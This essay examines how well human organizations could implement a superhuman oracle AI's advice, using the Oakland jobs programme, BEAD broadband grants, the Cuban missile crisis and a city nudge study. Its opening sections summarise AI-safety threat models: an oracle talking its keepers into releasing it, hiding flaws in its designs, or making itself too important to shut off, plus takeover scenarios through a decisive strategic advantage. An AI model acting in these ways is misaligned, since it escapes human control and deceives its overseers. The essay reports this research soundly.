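# How far human organizations could carry out the advice of a superhuman AI

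## Advice without action, and what it leaves to people

An advice-only AI, or oracle, answers questions but takes no action itself. Writers on AI safety took up the idea because it seemed to let people use a machine far more intelligent than any human without giving it hands, money or control over other machines. People have to carry out whatever it recommends. A government that asks an oracle how to double its electricity supply in five years receives a written answer, but still needs surveyors, contractors, permits and line crews to act on it.

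The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses oracles alongside other designs, including genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, explains that a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly distant objectives. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, describes the oracle in more physical terms, as a confined AI that has no manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. These writers did not think that confinement made a superhuman machine safe, because it might talk its keepers into releasing it, hand them a technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. Those dangers come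 from an oracle with aims of its own. Suppose instead that the oracle answers honestly and the leader who asked accepts its advice.

### Power through other people's hands

An honest oracle could still make that leader very powerful because, as Bostrom argues, each design can more or less imitate the others. A genie ordered only to answer questions works as an oracle, and an oracle asked for the easiest way to get a command carried out may give step-by-step instructions, or even the program code for a genie. Only the instructions matter here, since the code would let a machine do the work instead of people. Bostrom therefore treats the designs as having much the same ultimate capabilities but differing in how people can control them. He also thought that if the machine could give people a blueprint to inspect and follow, letting it act directly would add too little speed and convenience to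 justify giving up confinement. That judgement is sound only if people can follow the blueprint roughly as fast as necessary.

The extreme case of such power is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. How large the lead must be depends on the holder's situation, as *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe against every existing or future attack.

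It is unclear how much of this power would depend on human beings. Under an earlier post in the same reading group, Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader drew a parallel with the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men with better technology brought down large empires. Others objected that the conquests also owed much to disease and to the many local rebels who joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as one faction's strategic adviser. His forum comment isn't evidence about how a war would go, but in the scenario it describes, the AI's advantage depends on armies following its advice.

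A rough estimate in the same discussion is that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team could aim at something smaller than the whole economy, such as the major armies. Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A large state would need a far smaller multiple because it starts with a far greater share of the world's resources. In either case, people have to carry out the work that produces the gain, so the question is whether human execution limits the value of the advice.

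Some people expect AI's effects to take decades to arrive because organizations change slowly. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue instead that human labourers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

### Execution capacity

An organization's execution capacity is how complex a plan it can carry out, how fast it can do so, and how closely the result matches what the planner intended, which is called the plan's fidelity. An example from before planning was computerized shows why a single number can't measure all three. It comes from *Implementation* (Quade, 1980), a draft handbook chapter on systems analysis, the craft of studying a client's problem, comparing possible courses of action and recommending one.

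Suppose a city compares better buses, a streetcar line, an elevated railway and a subway, and chooses the subway. Its transport authority, which has handled only road traffic, must now reorganize, pass over managers with seniority and political connections, and hire specialists at higher salaries. Someone must choose the corner for the station nearest city hall, and the merchants on the losing corner will protest. Bus routes must change to meet the trains. Suburban stations need parking lots, which some neighbourhoods will oppose, and the authority may have to go to court for part of the land. Quade observes that the study favouring the subway probably settled none of this, because comparing the subway with streetcars did not require it.

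Complexity here means the number of different things that must fit together, many of them outside the authority's control. Speed is the time until trains run. Fidelity is whether the finished line serves the passengers it was intended for in the study. An authority can trade one for another, for instance by dropping two stations to open on time. It may paint bus lanes quickly and accurately but be very bad at building tunnels. A claim that an organization "executes well" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the kind of plan.

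An advice-only AI could give people a written plan to carry out unaided, or it could direct them moment by moment in response to what they do. The machine produces only words in both cases, but precautions meant to make it safer could limit either kind of advice. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers resetting the oracle after each run, which would hinder it from forming long-term plans, and restricting its output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow any attempt at manipulation. An oracle that was reset after each conversation would direct work poorly unless somebody described the job to it again every time. One restricted to those answers could not write the plan for a subway in any practical number of questions. A controller who wants the most useful advice therefore has to relax some of the limits that made the oracle attractive.

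A case from coal mining shows how much the delivery of advice can matter, apart from its quality. Collieries moved coal from the working faces to the shaft on a network of conveyor belts. Because faces advanced and ran out, engineers had to redesign the network every year or two, and a single overloaded belt could stop production back to the face. Analysts wrote computer simulations to help with the design. They began with the local problems of two collieries, discussed the results with the staff there, and then developed a general program under a joint committee chaired by a manager. Over twelve months they trained about 100 engineers. Each ran one simulation before going home, where most still needed some help from local specialists. After about a year, according to Quade, more than 100 collieries had used the technique, mostly without calling on the professional advisers.

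Three or four years later the analysts released a major improvement without the same preparation. The first users ran into serious difficulties, word spread that the program was unreliable, and staff refused to try it. Only a long trial under unusually strict conditions began to restore confidence. Quade reports no measurements that would separate the effect of training from that of faults in the new version, so the case supports only the modest conclusion that a technically better tool can do worse in use than its predecessor when users no longer have the same help. The local specialists had supplied something close to live direction, but most of the engineers could manage without it once they had learned the method.

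### The arithmetic of faster thinking

A simple formula gives a first estimate of what a faster thinker can add. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to computers that share out part of a calculation among many processors. Let *f* be the share of a project's total time that goes into thinking, and let an AI do that thinking *s* times faster. If the project took one unit of time before, it now takes (1 − *f*) for everything else plus *f*/*s* for the thinking. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

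speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which is the upper limit however fast the thinking becomes.

If a ten-year programme includes three years of analysis and design, *f* is 0.3, and instant thinking would still leave seven years of work, making the programme 1.43 times as fast. An adviser that thinks ten times faster than the human planners would achieve most of that gain, cutting the three years to under four months and the programme to 7.3 years, or 1.37 times as fast. One that thinks a thousand times faster, the speed that *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* uses as an illustration, would finish the analysis in a little over a day, but the other work would still take seven years. Faster thinking alone could make a project ten times faster only if thinking filled at least 90 per cent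 of the original schedule.

The same paper raises a similar doubt about computer hardware, a field where thinking ought to matter a great deal. It says it is by no means obvious that researchers' speed of thought is the main factor governing progress there. The paper also describes the ability to share information rapidly and work well together as a major bottleneck in human organizations. It argues that a committee of AI copies could outdo any human committee by escaping this bottleneck. The people who carry out the AI committee's plan would still face it.

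The formula rests on two assumptions, and real projects break both. The first is that the steps run in sequence. Suppose crews in the example start building after the first year of design, while the other two years of design continue alongside construction. Instant thinking then shortens the programme only from eight years to seven, a gain of 1.14, because faster thinking saves no time when nobody was waiting for it.

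The formula also assumes that the remaining steps stay as they are. A superhuman planner could help most by changing them, because a better plan may remove steps. If the oracle finds a route for the line that needs no contested land, and this cuts the remaining seven years to five, the gain rises to 2. Some of the seven years may also be spent tearing out work that a bad design made necessary, and good advice would save that time too. The ceiling of 1.43 applies only if the adviser reaches the same plan sooner. Amdahl's law can't give a ceiling for a different plan until someone works out which steps that plan still needs.

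Individual steps can also take longer. *Superintelligence 15* notes that human oversight causes little delay if people check in with a machine once a day, but could make everything very slow if they must fully understand each decision before it takes effect. An ingenious plan unlike any that people in the organization have seen may take longer to explain and approve than a familiar one.

Deciding what counts as thinking is also difficult. The seven years of "doing" include time when foremen puzzle over drawings and crews stand idle until a manager decides. A written plan can shorten those hours only if it answers the questions in advance, while live direction can answer them as they come up. If two of the seven years are spent this way, the thinking that live direction could reach makes up 0.5 of the programme rather than 0.3, and the ceiling rises from 1.43 to 2 although the work is the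 same.

### What organizations did with human advice

Human systems analysts faced the problem of getting advice carried out long before AI could give any. The early analysts worked for armed forces and industrial firms, where a strong line of authority usually ensured that the organization carried out its leaders' decisions, although with some inefficiency and modification. Their main difficulty was getting managers to accept the analysis. Quade recounts that when analysts moved into housing, health, education and welfare, carrying out the advice became such a serious problem that some people dismissed systems analysis as worthless for social policy.

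He relies on a warning that K. A. Archibald gave in 1970. Even after leaders accept a recommendation, the operating levels are likely to revise it radically, so the resulting programme may look little like the one the analyst and leaders had in mind. Archibald distinguished this from the more familiar failure, in which an organization does what the analyst proposed but doesn't get the expected results. A superhuman adviser's better forecasts would directly reduce this familiar kind of failure. They would reduce the other kind only if they covered the behaviour of everyone who handles the plan, and if the adviser could find a version that would still work after they had changed it.

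Some of that behaviour is manoeuvring. Eugene Bardach, whose studies of American social programmes Quade draws on, described agencies that diverted a programme's money to other purposes, often equally worthy ones, and outside interests that attached themselves to a successful programme until their aims displaced its original one. Other obstacles are smaller and harder for those in charge to see. A change to New York City's pattern of garbage collection was seriously delayed because it disrupted car pools. An AI could easily have planned around the car pools if somebody had told it about them.

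Some departures from a plan are helpful. Operators have saved more than one badly designed computer system from collapse because they understood how it worked better than the designer did. A storekeeper who sees a wrong part number on a requisition often remembers the right one, and he can guess where a colleague has mislaid the item. A superhuman plan would presumably contain fewer errors, but parts would still be misplaced and records would still be out of date. An organization that followed the plan's instructions to the letter would lose the storekeeper's help with these problems.

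Quade's chapter shows that the problem existed but not how large it was. The chapter was a working draft with limited review, and Archibald's statement is a warning that includes no count of how many recommendations ended up changed. Most of the chapter's remedies involve more analysis. Quade wanted analysts to involve the client's staff from the start, work out who has to do what, when and how for each option, and write scenarios of what might go wrong. He admitted that he had little practical advice beyond fairly obvious guidelines. Bardach thought the interplay of interests was too complicated for any social science model, and recommended inventing plausible stories about it and revising the programme until the stories ended better.

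A superhuman adviser could invent far more of these stories, and probably far better ones, before construction of the subway began. That is an advantage over the analysts of 1980, possibly a large one. But as Quade says of the transport authority's suppliers, people whose services the project needs are unlikely to cooperate unless it is in their interest. Some of those involved will not be sure what their interests are, and the authority would still have to get each of them to agree.

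## The Oakland jobs programme and the arithmetic of many agreements

A project can stall even when everyone whose agreement it needs wants it to succeed. The standard example is a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, in the 1960s. In *Implementation* (1973), Pressman and Wildavsky reconstructed what happened from hundreds of interviews over four years.

Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA) in 1965 to bring work to places with persistent unemployment. Its officials chose Oakland partly because they feared a riot there like the one in the Watts district of Los Angeles. In 1966 they announced about $23 million for public works, which they expected to create 3,000 jobs. They wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of them from racial minorities. One project was an aircraft hangar. An April 1966 newspaper caption in the collection of the Oakland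 Museum of California put its price at $10.6 million. The Port of Oakland, a local public agency, would build it with federal money and lease it to World Airways, which would hire unemployed residents in return.

After several years almost nothing had happened on the ground, although conditions had looked good. James Wicker, an Oakland resident who reviewed the book in 1973, described a highly competent city manager, able department heads and a port with a worldwide reputation for its container programme. The EDA committed more than $20 million within months. In *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), a retrospective essay on the book, O'Toole adds that local actors seemed to favour the project, with little apparent conflict.

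### Who had to agree to what

The EDA wanted a contract that would let it reclaim its money if World Airways did not hire the people it had promised to. The airline objected, and after long negotiations it accepted only a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The EDA used the request to press for firmer hiring commitments, and bargained until early 1969, when it refused the money. Construction stalled in the meantime, and World Airways replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

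Many of Oakland's unemployed young people had left school without basic skills and needed training before they could maintain aircraft. The training programme needed its own approvals from the airline, the EDA, California's employment department and units of the federal departments of labour and of health, education and welfare. Reviews and negotiations took nearly two years, and then the health, education and welfare department vetoed the plan. Nobody signed contracts for the hangar's architectural drawings until mid-1971, five years after the EDA's announcement.

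None of these participants opposed jobs for the unemployed. The airline wanted to limit its financial risk, the Port wanted somebody to cover its extra costs, and the EDA wanted promises it could enforce. Pressman and Wildavsky called this difficulty the complexity of joint action, in which many participants must act together although each has its own priorities and timetable. In a passage O'Toole quotes, they wrote that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Differences in urgency were one such cause. *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977) describes a task force of mostly young EDA staff who were supposed to hurry the project along. The agency's Washington staff apparently did not share their urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that the task force sped anything up.

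The programme's results are less certain than its reputation for achieving little suggests. The usual estimate, drawn from the book, is that by the end of 1971 the EDA had paid out about $10 million and created at most 100 jobs, few of them for the long-term unemployed. Miernyk gives a total of more than $26 million for 53 projects by the end of 1972, which may include money that the EDA had approved but not yet paid. Oakland's mayor protested that a new marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them for minorities. Miernyk thought it was difficult to judge the results objectively because the employment statistics combined five counties. The mayor's figure also does not show how many of those workers had been unemployed before, or how many of the jobs depended on the federal money.

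The evidence of failure is therefore much stronger for the hangar and its training scheme than for the EDA's Oakland projects as a whole. Even the hangar may have been built late rather than abandoned, since National Academies Press has published a picture of a building at the airport whose first occupant was World Airways.

### Seventy clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, the moments at which participants had to agree before the programme could continue. Several bodies often had to consent at the same decision point, so the programme needed 70 separate clearances. Suppose that each participant agrees with probability *p*, that the decisions are independent, and that a single refusal ends the programme. The chance of getting through *n* clearances is then the product of the separate chances:

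P(success) = *p*ⁿ

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 | Chance of all 10, if the plan needs only 10 | Clearances at which success becomes less likely than failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.50 | 0.90 | 69 |
| 0.95 | about 0.03 | 0.60 | 14 |
| 0.90 | about 0.0006 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.80 | about 0.00000016 | 0.11 | 4 |

A planner would reasonably call any one of these steps safe if it had a 95 per cent chance of agreement, but a programme of 70 such steps would fail 97 times in 100. For the programme to have a 90 per cent chance of success, each participant would have to agree 99.85 per cent of the time, refusing about once in 665 requests.

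Delay also accumulates with each agreement, by addition instead of multiplication. *Local Implementation of Public Policy* (Boulay, 1981) lists three elements in the book's model of delay: how strongly the people deciding feel about the matter, what resources they have, and how negative their attitudes to the programme are. Even someone who mildly favours a project may put off answering. If each answer takes three weeks and each request waits for the previous answer, 70 answers take 210 weeks, or about four years, even if nobody refuses.

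### Asking again

Many large federal programmes succeed, though on these assumptions hardly any should. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) argued that the multiplication was correct but left out much of what people do to get agreement. They ask again after a refusal, bundle several clearances into one package, cut parts of the policy that attract objections, and win early supporters whose agreement makes others more willing to join. Including these tactics in the calculation made her much more optimistic about the chance of success.

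Persistence alone greatly raises the chance of getting all 70 clearances. If a participant agrees with probability 0.8 each time and the planner may ask three times, a clearance fails only when all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Each clearance therefore passes with probability 0.992, and all 70 pass with probability 0.992⁷⁰, or about 0.57. With only one attempt per clearance, the probability of passing all 70 is 0.00000016.

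Retries take time, though less than one might expect. Everyone gets a first request, a fifth of the participants need a second and one in 25 needs a third, so each clearance takes 1.24 requests on average and 70 clearances take about 87. If the requests go out one after another and each takes three weeks, the 17 extra requests add nearly a year to the original four years. They add more than four years if each new attempt takes three months because the parties must renegotiate the proposal. If all 70 requests could go out on the same day, even three rounds of three weeks would be over in nine weeks. Real programmes fall in between, because some participants can't judge a proposal until others have settled their part. In Oakland, nobody could design the training properly without knowing which jobs the airline would offer.

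Bundling helps because fewer probabilities have to be multiplied together. If a planner can group the 70 clearances into ten packages, each still with a 0.8 chance of acceptance, the chance of overall success rises to 0.11 with one try per package and to 0.92 with three. This assumes that larger packages are no harder to accept, which is doubtful when they give each participant more to object to. Early support can help almost as much as bundling. If the first ten participants each agree with probability 0.95, and their support raises the probability for each of the other 60 to 0.999, the programme's chance of success is 0.56 instead of 0.03.

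The retry calculation also has a weakness, because it treats each new request as independent of earlier ones. A body that refused because it was busy may well agree next month, but one that refused because the plan would cost it money probably won't. Suppose that half of the refusals in the example are firm, so that one participant in ten always refuses. Each clearance then has at most a 0.9 chance, and the programme's chance falls back to 0.0006 even with unlimited retries.

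Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and concluded that the original model's probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of how organizations carry out policy. The 0.8 in the example above has no empirical basis either. The product rule is still useful for showing which changes to a plan would matter most, but the 0.03 and the 0.57 are not forecasts for an actual programme.

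### American broadband grants, 2021 to 2026

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in November 2021, allows a rough test. It set aside $42.45 billion, mainly to extend fast internet service to places without it. As in Oakland, there was wide agreement on the goal. The law had support from both parties, and the money was available.

The programme then needed a long series of approvals. The federal government fixed each state's allocation in June 2023, about 19 months after the law passed. States drew up plans and provisionally chose internet companies to build the networks. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had to approve each plan, and the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to clear the grant agreement before the state could sign it and draw its money.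 After that final approval, states had six months to finish contracts with the companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *States Working on Finalizing BEAD Contracts, Beginning NEPA Reviews* (2026). Projects also faced environmental reviews and local permits.

By late February 2026, more than four years after the law, the NTIA had approved the plans of 47 states. Broadband Breakfast's *BEAD Plans Approved* (2026) reported that 35 of those had also passed the NIST review and only 20 had signed their final agreements. Louisiana already had projects under way. The last plan, from Illinois, won approval on 25 August 2026, after the NTIA repeatedly sent it back for failing to find enough savings. Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved* reports that Michigan signed contracts the next day with 17 of its 29 chosen organizations and expected construction to start in September. Several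 states were building by late September, but Broadband Breakfast's *Building BEAD* (2026) still described the next phase as dependent on workable contracts and timely permits.

All 56 states and territories won approval for their plans. If each plan had faced a single decision with a 95 per cent chance of approval, the chance of all 56 being approved would have been under 6 per cent. Bowen would have predicted the better result, because states revised rejected plans and tried again. The plans also did not depend on one another, so Louisiana could build while Illinois was still negotiating. BEAD is therefore evidence against the original model as a prediction of failure. It fits the argument about delay much better, since nearly five years passed between the law and the last approval.

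Some of the delay came from the reopening of clearances, which neither calculation includes because both treat a clearance as permanent. The Trump administration changed the programme's rules to reduce the cost of construction, and the NTIA asked states to negotiate some awards down before it would approve them. Pressman and Wildavsky had noticed in Oakland that participants must maintain agreements after reaching them. A longer schedule leaves more time for an election, a new official or a higher price to disrupt those agreements.

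The revisions also cut Illinois's planned spending from $990 million in its draft to $831 million, and the number of homes and businesses due to receive fibre from more than 117,000 to 97,000. *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the approved plans across the country put $18.2 billion into construction, or 43 per cent of the original sum. They cover 3.79 million locations, 63 per cent by fibre and 22 per cent by satellite. The government had not yet settled how states could use the remaining $21 billion or so.

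People dispute whether these cuts made the programme worse, and some of the cuts look like real savings. In Alaska, the company Quintillion accepted a cut in its awards from more than $127 million to nearly $48 million, while the number of locations it would serve fell by only 82, to 1,028. Quintillion has not yet shown that it can build the network for that price.

### What an adviser could change

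A superhuman adviser could probably raise the chance of each agreement a lot. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the chance of getting all 70 from about 3 per cent to about 50 per cent, whereas halving the number of agreements at 0.95 lifts it only to 17 per cent. To do this, the adviser would have to anticipate each participant's objections and change the proposal before anyone saw it. Illinois might have submitted an acceptable plan much sooner if somebody had worked out which savings the NTIA would insist on. If someone still refused, the adviser could rewrite the proposal overnight, but the reviewer might still take three weeks to read it.

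An adviser could also suggest a better order for the steps. The EDA announced its grants before World Airways had accepted enforceable hiring terms, so the agency was already publicly committed when they began to bargain. An adviser could have recommended settling the terms first, or approaching several airlines at once. It could also work out which approvals depend on one another and send out the rest together. For BEAD, the Commerce Secretary might have been able to run more of the NTIA and NIST reviews at the same time, since both agencies belong to his department.

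Redesigning the plan to need fewer clearances is harder to do by advice alone. In Oakland the adviser might have suggested dropping the hangar and paying any employer a fixed sum for each long-term unemployed person it hired and kept for a year. The EDA would then have had no construction overruns to argue about and no need to reclaim money from an airline. But Miernyk lists the EDA's programmes as public works, business loans, technical assistance and planning grants. A wage subsidy would probably have required new authority from Congress, where many people would also have had to agree.

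An essay from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argues that this kind of legal obstacle is the main one. It attributes the problems of American infrastructure to a series of veto points and, more deeply, to laws that prescribe a process for every decision because lawmakers don't trust officials to weigh costs and benefits. If that is right, an adviser can help officials complete the process faster but can't let them skip it. Some of the steps also catch mistakes in the plan or protect people whom the project would harm, so a leader with the power to abolish those steps might not want to.

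Money can reduce some delays without a change in the law. The head of the NTIA has suggested she would support spending part of the leftover BEAD funds on speeding up local permits. Other agreements depend on parties that officials can't force to sign. In February 2026, SpaceX had still not signed its contract with Louisiana, because it wanted extra conditions on performance testing and financial reporting, which the Commerce Secretary rejected.

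## Standing routines in the Cuban missile crisis and in 30 American cities

After everyone has agreed to a plan, an organization still has to carry it out. Large organizations do most of their work by standard operating procedures, which are rehearsed routines for recurring tasks. A fire crew, for example, can connect a hose quickly and with little discussion because its members have practised it. The same crew may be slow and clumsy at a job it has never rehearsed, however clearly somebody explains it.

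The political scientist Graham Allison built a theory of government on this observation, first in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) and then in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. People usually explain a government's actions by asking what its leaders wanted, an approach Allison called the rational-actor model. His governmental-politics model instead explains policy as the result of bargaining among officials, and his organizational-process model explains it as the output of large organizations following their routines. In this last model, leaders choose from a short list of things their organizations already know how to do, and the routine settles many details the leaders never considered. Allison argued that existing equipment, people and routines exhaust "the range of buttons that leaders can push".

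His main case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed them on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent a week deciding whether to bomb the missiles, invade the island or stop ships from bringing more weapons. They chose a naval blockade, which began on 24 October, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later withdrew the missiles. Allison and Zelikow (1999) rewrote the account for the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, after both governments' records became available, and conceded that some of the original explanations were wrong.

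### The air strike

From the first day, Kennedy was drawn to a small, quick attack on the missiles. The Air Force based its response on a contingency plan, Oplan 312. Its planners divided each target into aim points, used practice bombing to estimate how many aircraft each point needed, and added up the sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). They counted a 90 per cent chance of destruction as success, because a much higher chance required far more aircraft. For instance, if each sortie has a one-in-four chance of destroying a target, eight sorties give about a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁸), but a 99 per cent chance takes 16.

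If the 90 per cent figure applied separately to each of the 24 launch positions for medium-range missiles, the chance of destroying them all would be only 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy from the beginning that a single strike could not guarantee complete success.

The planned strike also kept growing. The smallest version covered the missiles and the suspected warhead stores. A larger one added bombers and fighters that might attack Florida, and the next added the Soviet anti-aircraft sites, because the Air Force believed in suppressing defences before sending pilots against other targets. Kennedy kept returning to a more limited attack, but by 18 October his top civilian and military officials agreed that they needed at least the version with the anti-aircraft sites. Within a week the planned sorties rose from 194 to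 between 350 and 500. Kennedy gave up the quick strike on 21 October, after the general in charge of planning it convinced him that it would look like Pearl Harbor and still not destroy all the missiles.

The Air Force's methods clearly shaped the option that reached the president, who, according to Allison and Zelikow, only dimly understood how the planners had arrived at it. But some of the growth came from new photographs that revealed more targets, and the south-eastern United States did lack air defences against planes from Cuba. Kennedy also had a detailed option in October partly because in late August he had ordered a study of ways to eliminate any Cuban installation that could launch a nuclear attack. Partly in response, the Air Force rewrote what had been an abstract plan, built a model of a Cuban aircraft shelter in Nevada and practised bombing it. It was moving aircraft and supplies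 to Florida at least a week before anyone photographed the missiles.

### The blockade and an alert in Europe

The best-known story in the 1971 book, about the blockade, is also the least reliable. Kennedy wanted the Navy to intercept ships close to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to reconsider. The Navy preferred a line about 500 miles out, beyond the range of fighters on the island, and Allison argued that the Navy kept to that line despite the president's order. He also retold a quarrel in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked exactly how the Navy would stop the first ship, and Admiral George Anderson answered by holding up a manual of naval regulations.

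Researchers who later examined naval records doubted that the Navy had disobeyed an order about the line, and the story of the quarrel depends on participants' recollections. If those doubts are justified, the episode is mainly evidence of a disagreement over how closely a civilian should supervise naval details. It is a weak example of a routine prevailing over a president's orders.

A more useful example comes from Europe, where on 22 October General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, agreed with the British prime minister that the alliance should not go on alert, since mobilization had sometimes caused war. His judgement impressed Kennedy. Yet Allison and Zelikow, drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan, report that the American Air Force commander in Europe did everything he could to make his aircraft readier for nuclear combat, and placed many of them on nuclear alert. He was following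 the wishes of his Air Force superiors in Washington. Kennedy's approval of restraint therefore did not keep the aircraft off alert, though the case shows the influence of a second chain of command at least as much as that of a routine.

### Missile sites that analysts could recognize

The Soviets took great care to hide the missiles on the way to Cuba. The missiles travelled below deck on ships designed for the timber trade, and soldiers landed in civilian clothes. But construction teams then built the sites exactly as they did at home, with complexes about five miles apart and anti-aircraft missiles in the usual pattern around them. American analysts could identify the sites because they had photographs of similar ones in the Soviet Union and a construction manual from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who passed documents to American intelligence.

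The Soviet forces brought other habits to Cuba besides the layout. The soldiers in sports shirts formed ranks on the docks and displayed army insignia outside their barracks. They brought a spare missile for every two launchers, although American forces would almost certainly have destroyed the unprotected launchers before anyone could reload. Construction teams made little attempt at camouflage and began working around the clock only after the United States announced the blockade.

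*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) acknowledges that there may have been sound engineering reasons for the standard layout. The lack of camouflage is harder to defend. The troops evidently had the means to cover the sites, because they hurried to do so after the Americans had publicly identified them.

Khrushchev did get one part of the plan changed. He wanted to be able to shoot down any reconnaissance aircraft, so in July the Soviets rearranged the deployment to put the anti-aircraft missiles in place first. The network was apparently ready by 9 October, but nobody fired at the American aircraft that flew over the missile sites five days later. His subordinates had made the change without achieving its purpose.

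The routines also helped the Soviets, who moved more than 40,000 people and over 100 shiploads of equipment across the Atlantic to Cuba and built the medium-range missile sites at a speed observers called remarkable. Teams that had to invent a less recognizable layout would probably have taken longer.

### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Bendor and Hammond's main objection is to Allison's inference that, because officials follow simple rules, organizations behave in simple, predictable ways. Simple rules can produce complex behavior. Chess has six kinds of piece, each of which moves in only a few ways, yet nobody could play through all the possible games. A rule can even produce erratic results without any element of chance. One of Bendor and Hammond's examples repeatedly replaces a number *x* with 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.8605 and 0.4441,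 and the values never settle down.

Even a few routines can be combined in many ways, which is encouraging for a superhuman adviser. If an organization has 20 routines and a plan uses five different ones in a particular order, there are about 1.86 million possible sequences (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16). Most would be useless, but a planner able to search them might find a new plan made entirely of steps people already know. People would still have to rehearse the unfamiliar handovers between those steps.

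Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison was wrong to compare organizations with a perfectly rational individual, which made their routines look like obstacles. Herbert Simon, the organization theorist whose work Allison drew on, had started from the limits of people's attention. Simon saw routines as a help, because a practised response leaves people free to think about whatever is new. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have run a blockade if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot.

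A standing routine helped American intelligence discover the missiles in Cuba. In September 1962 it received more than 800 reports from Cuban refugees, two of which described a truck convoy that seemed to be towing ballistic missiles towards San Cristobal. Analysts noticed the match because they had an established procedure for comparing reports by location. In the first days of October they prepared a target card on the area, which helped direct a reconnaissance aircraft there. About a month still passed between the first refugee's observation and the aircraft's photographs, partly because officials argued over the flight and then had to wait for clear weather.

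An organization can also be more reliable than its parts. While developing the Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams work independently on the same key component. If each of *n* teams has a chance *p* of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 0.875 for three teams with a 50% chance each. Only one team has to succeed, whereas in Oakland each additional participant made success less likely because all of them had to agree.

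Bendor and Hammond mostly left the historical evidence aside. In a critique from the same year, David Welch questioned both the reasoning of Allison's models and the evidence for them. Hoyt (2000) lists both works among several high-profile critiques. These criticisms, and the Air Force's preparations in September, make the claim that leaders can choose only from existing routines look too strong. It is still plausible that people carry out a rehearsed action faster than a new one, and that they keep its habits even when the plan doesn't need them. One crisis can't show how strong this tendency is, especially since historians pay most attention to its oddest episodes.

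### Seventy-three tested letters and emails

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The team designs nudges, small changes in wording or presentation that steer people without forcing them. In one trial, a city sent some drivers with overdue traffic fines its usual letter and others a simplified version, then compared how many in each group paid within three months. Across the trials, the nudges raised the outcome the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 per cent.

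Conditions for adoption were unusually good. The messages were cheap, and city staff had helped to design them and had cleared them with lawyers and communications officers before the trial began. For a year from March 2021, the researchers asked every department what it had sent since the trial. They counted a design as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested nudges in that time. By this generous standard, cities adopted 20 of the 73, or 27 per cent. Few staff seem to have forgotten the results, since 14 of the 15 who recalled them did so correctly.

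The researchers also asked 118 people, mostly academics and practitioners, to predict the answers. A policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues compares the counts with these forecasts.

| Trials | Designs adopted | Adoption rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 73 | 27% | 32% |
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% | 23% |
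| Positive and significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% | 47% |
| City already sent such a message | 14 of 21 | 67% | 41% |
| Message was new | 6 of 52 | 12% | 30% |

A successful trial made hardly any difference to adoption. Larger effects may have helped somewhat. Adoption rose from 17 per cent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent in the third with the largest, but with so few trials that difference could be chance. The 55-point gap in adoption between existing and new messages is very unlikely to be chance, and the forecasters had expected a gap of only 11 points.

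### Why the existing messages did better

DellaVigna and colleagues found nearly the same gap for digital messages as for paper ones, which suggests that money isn't the main explanation. Existing letters already have a place in the budget, but if that explained most of the gap, the gap should be smaller for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

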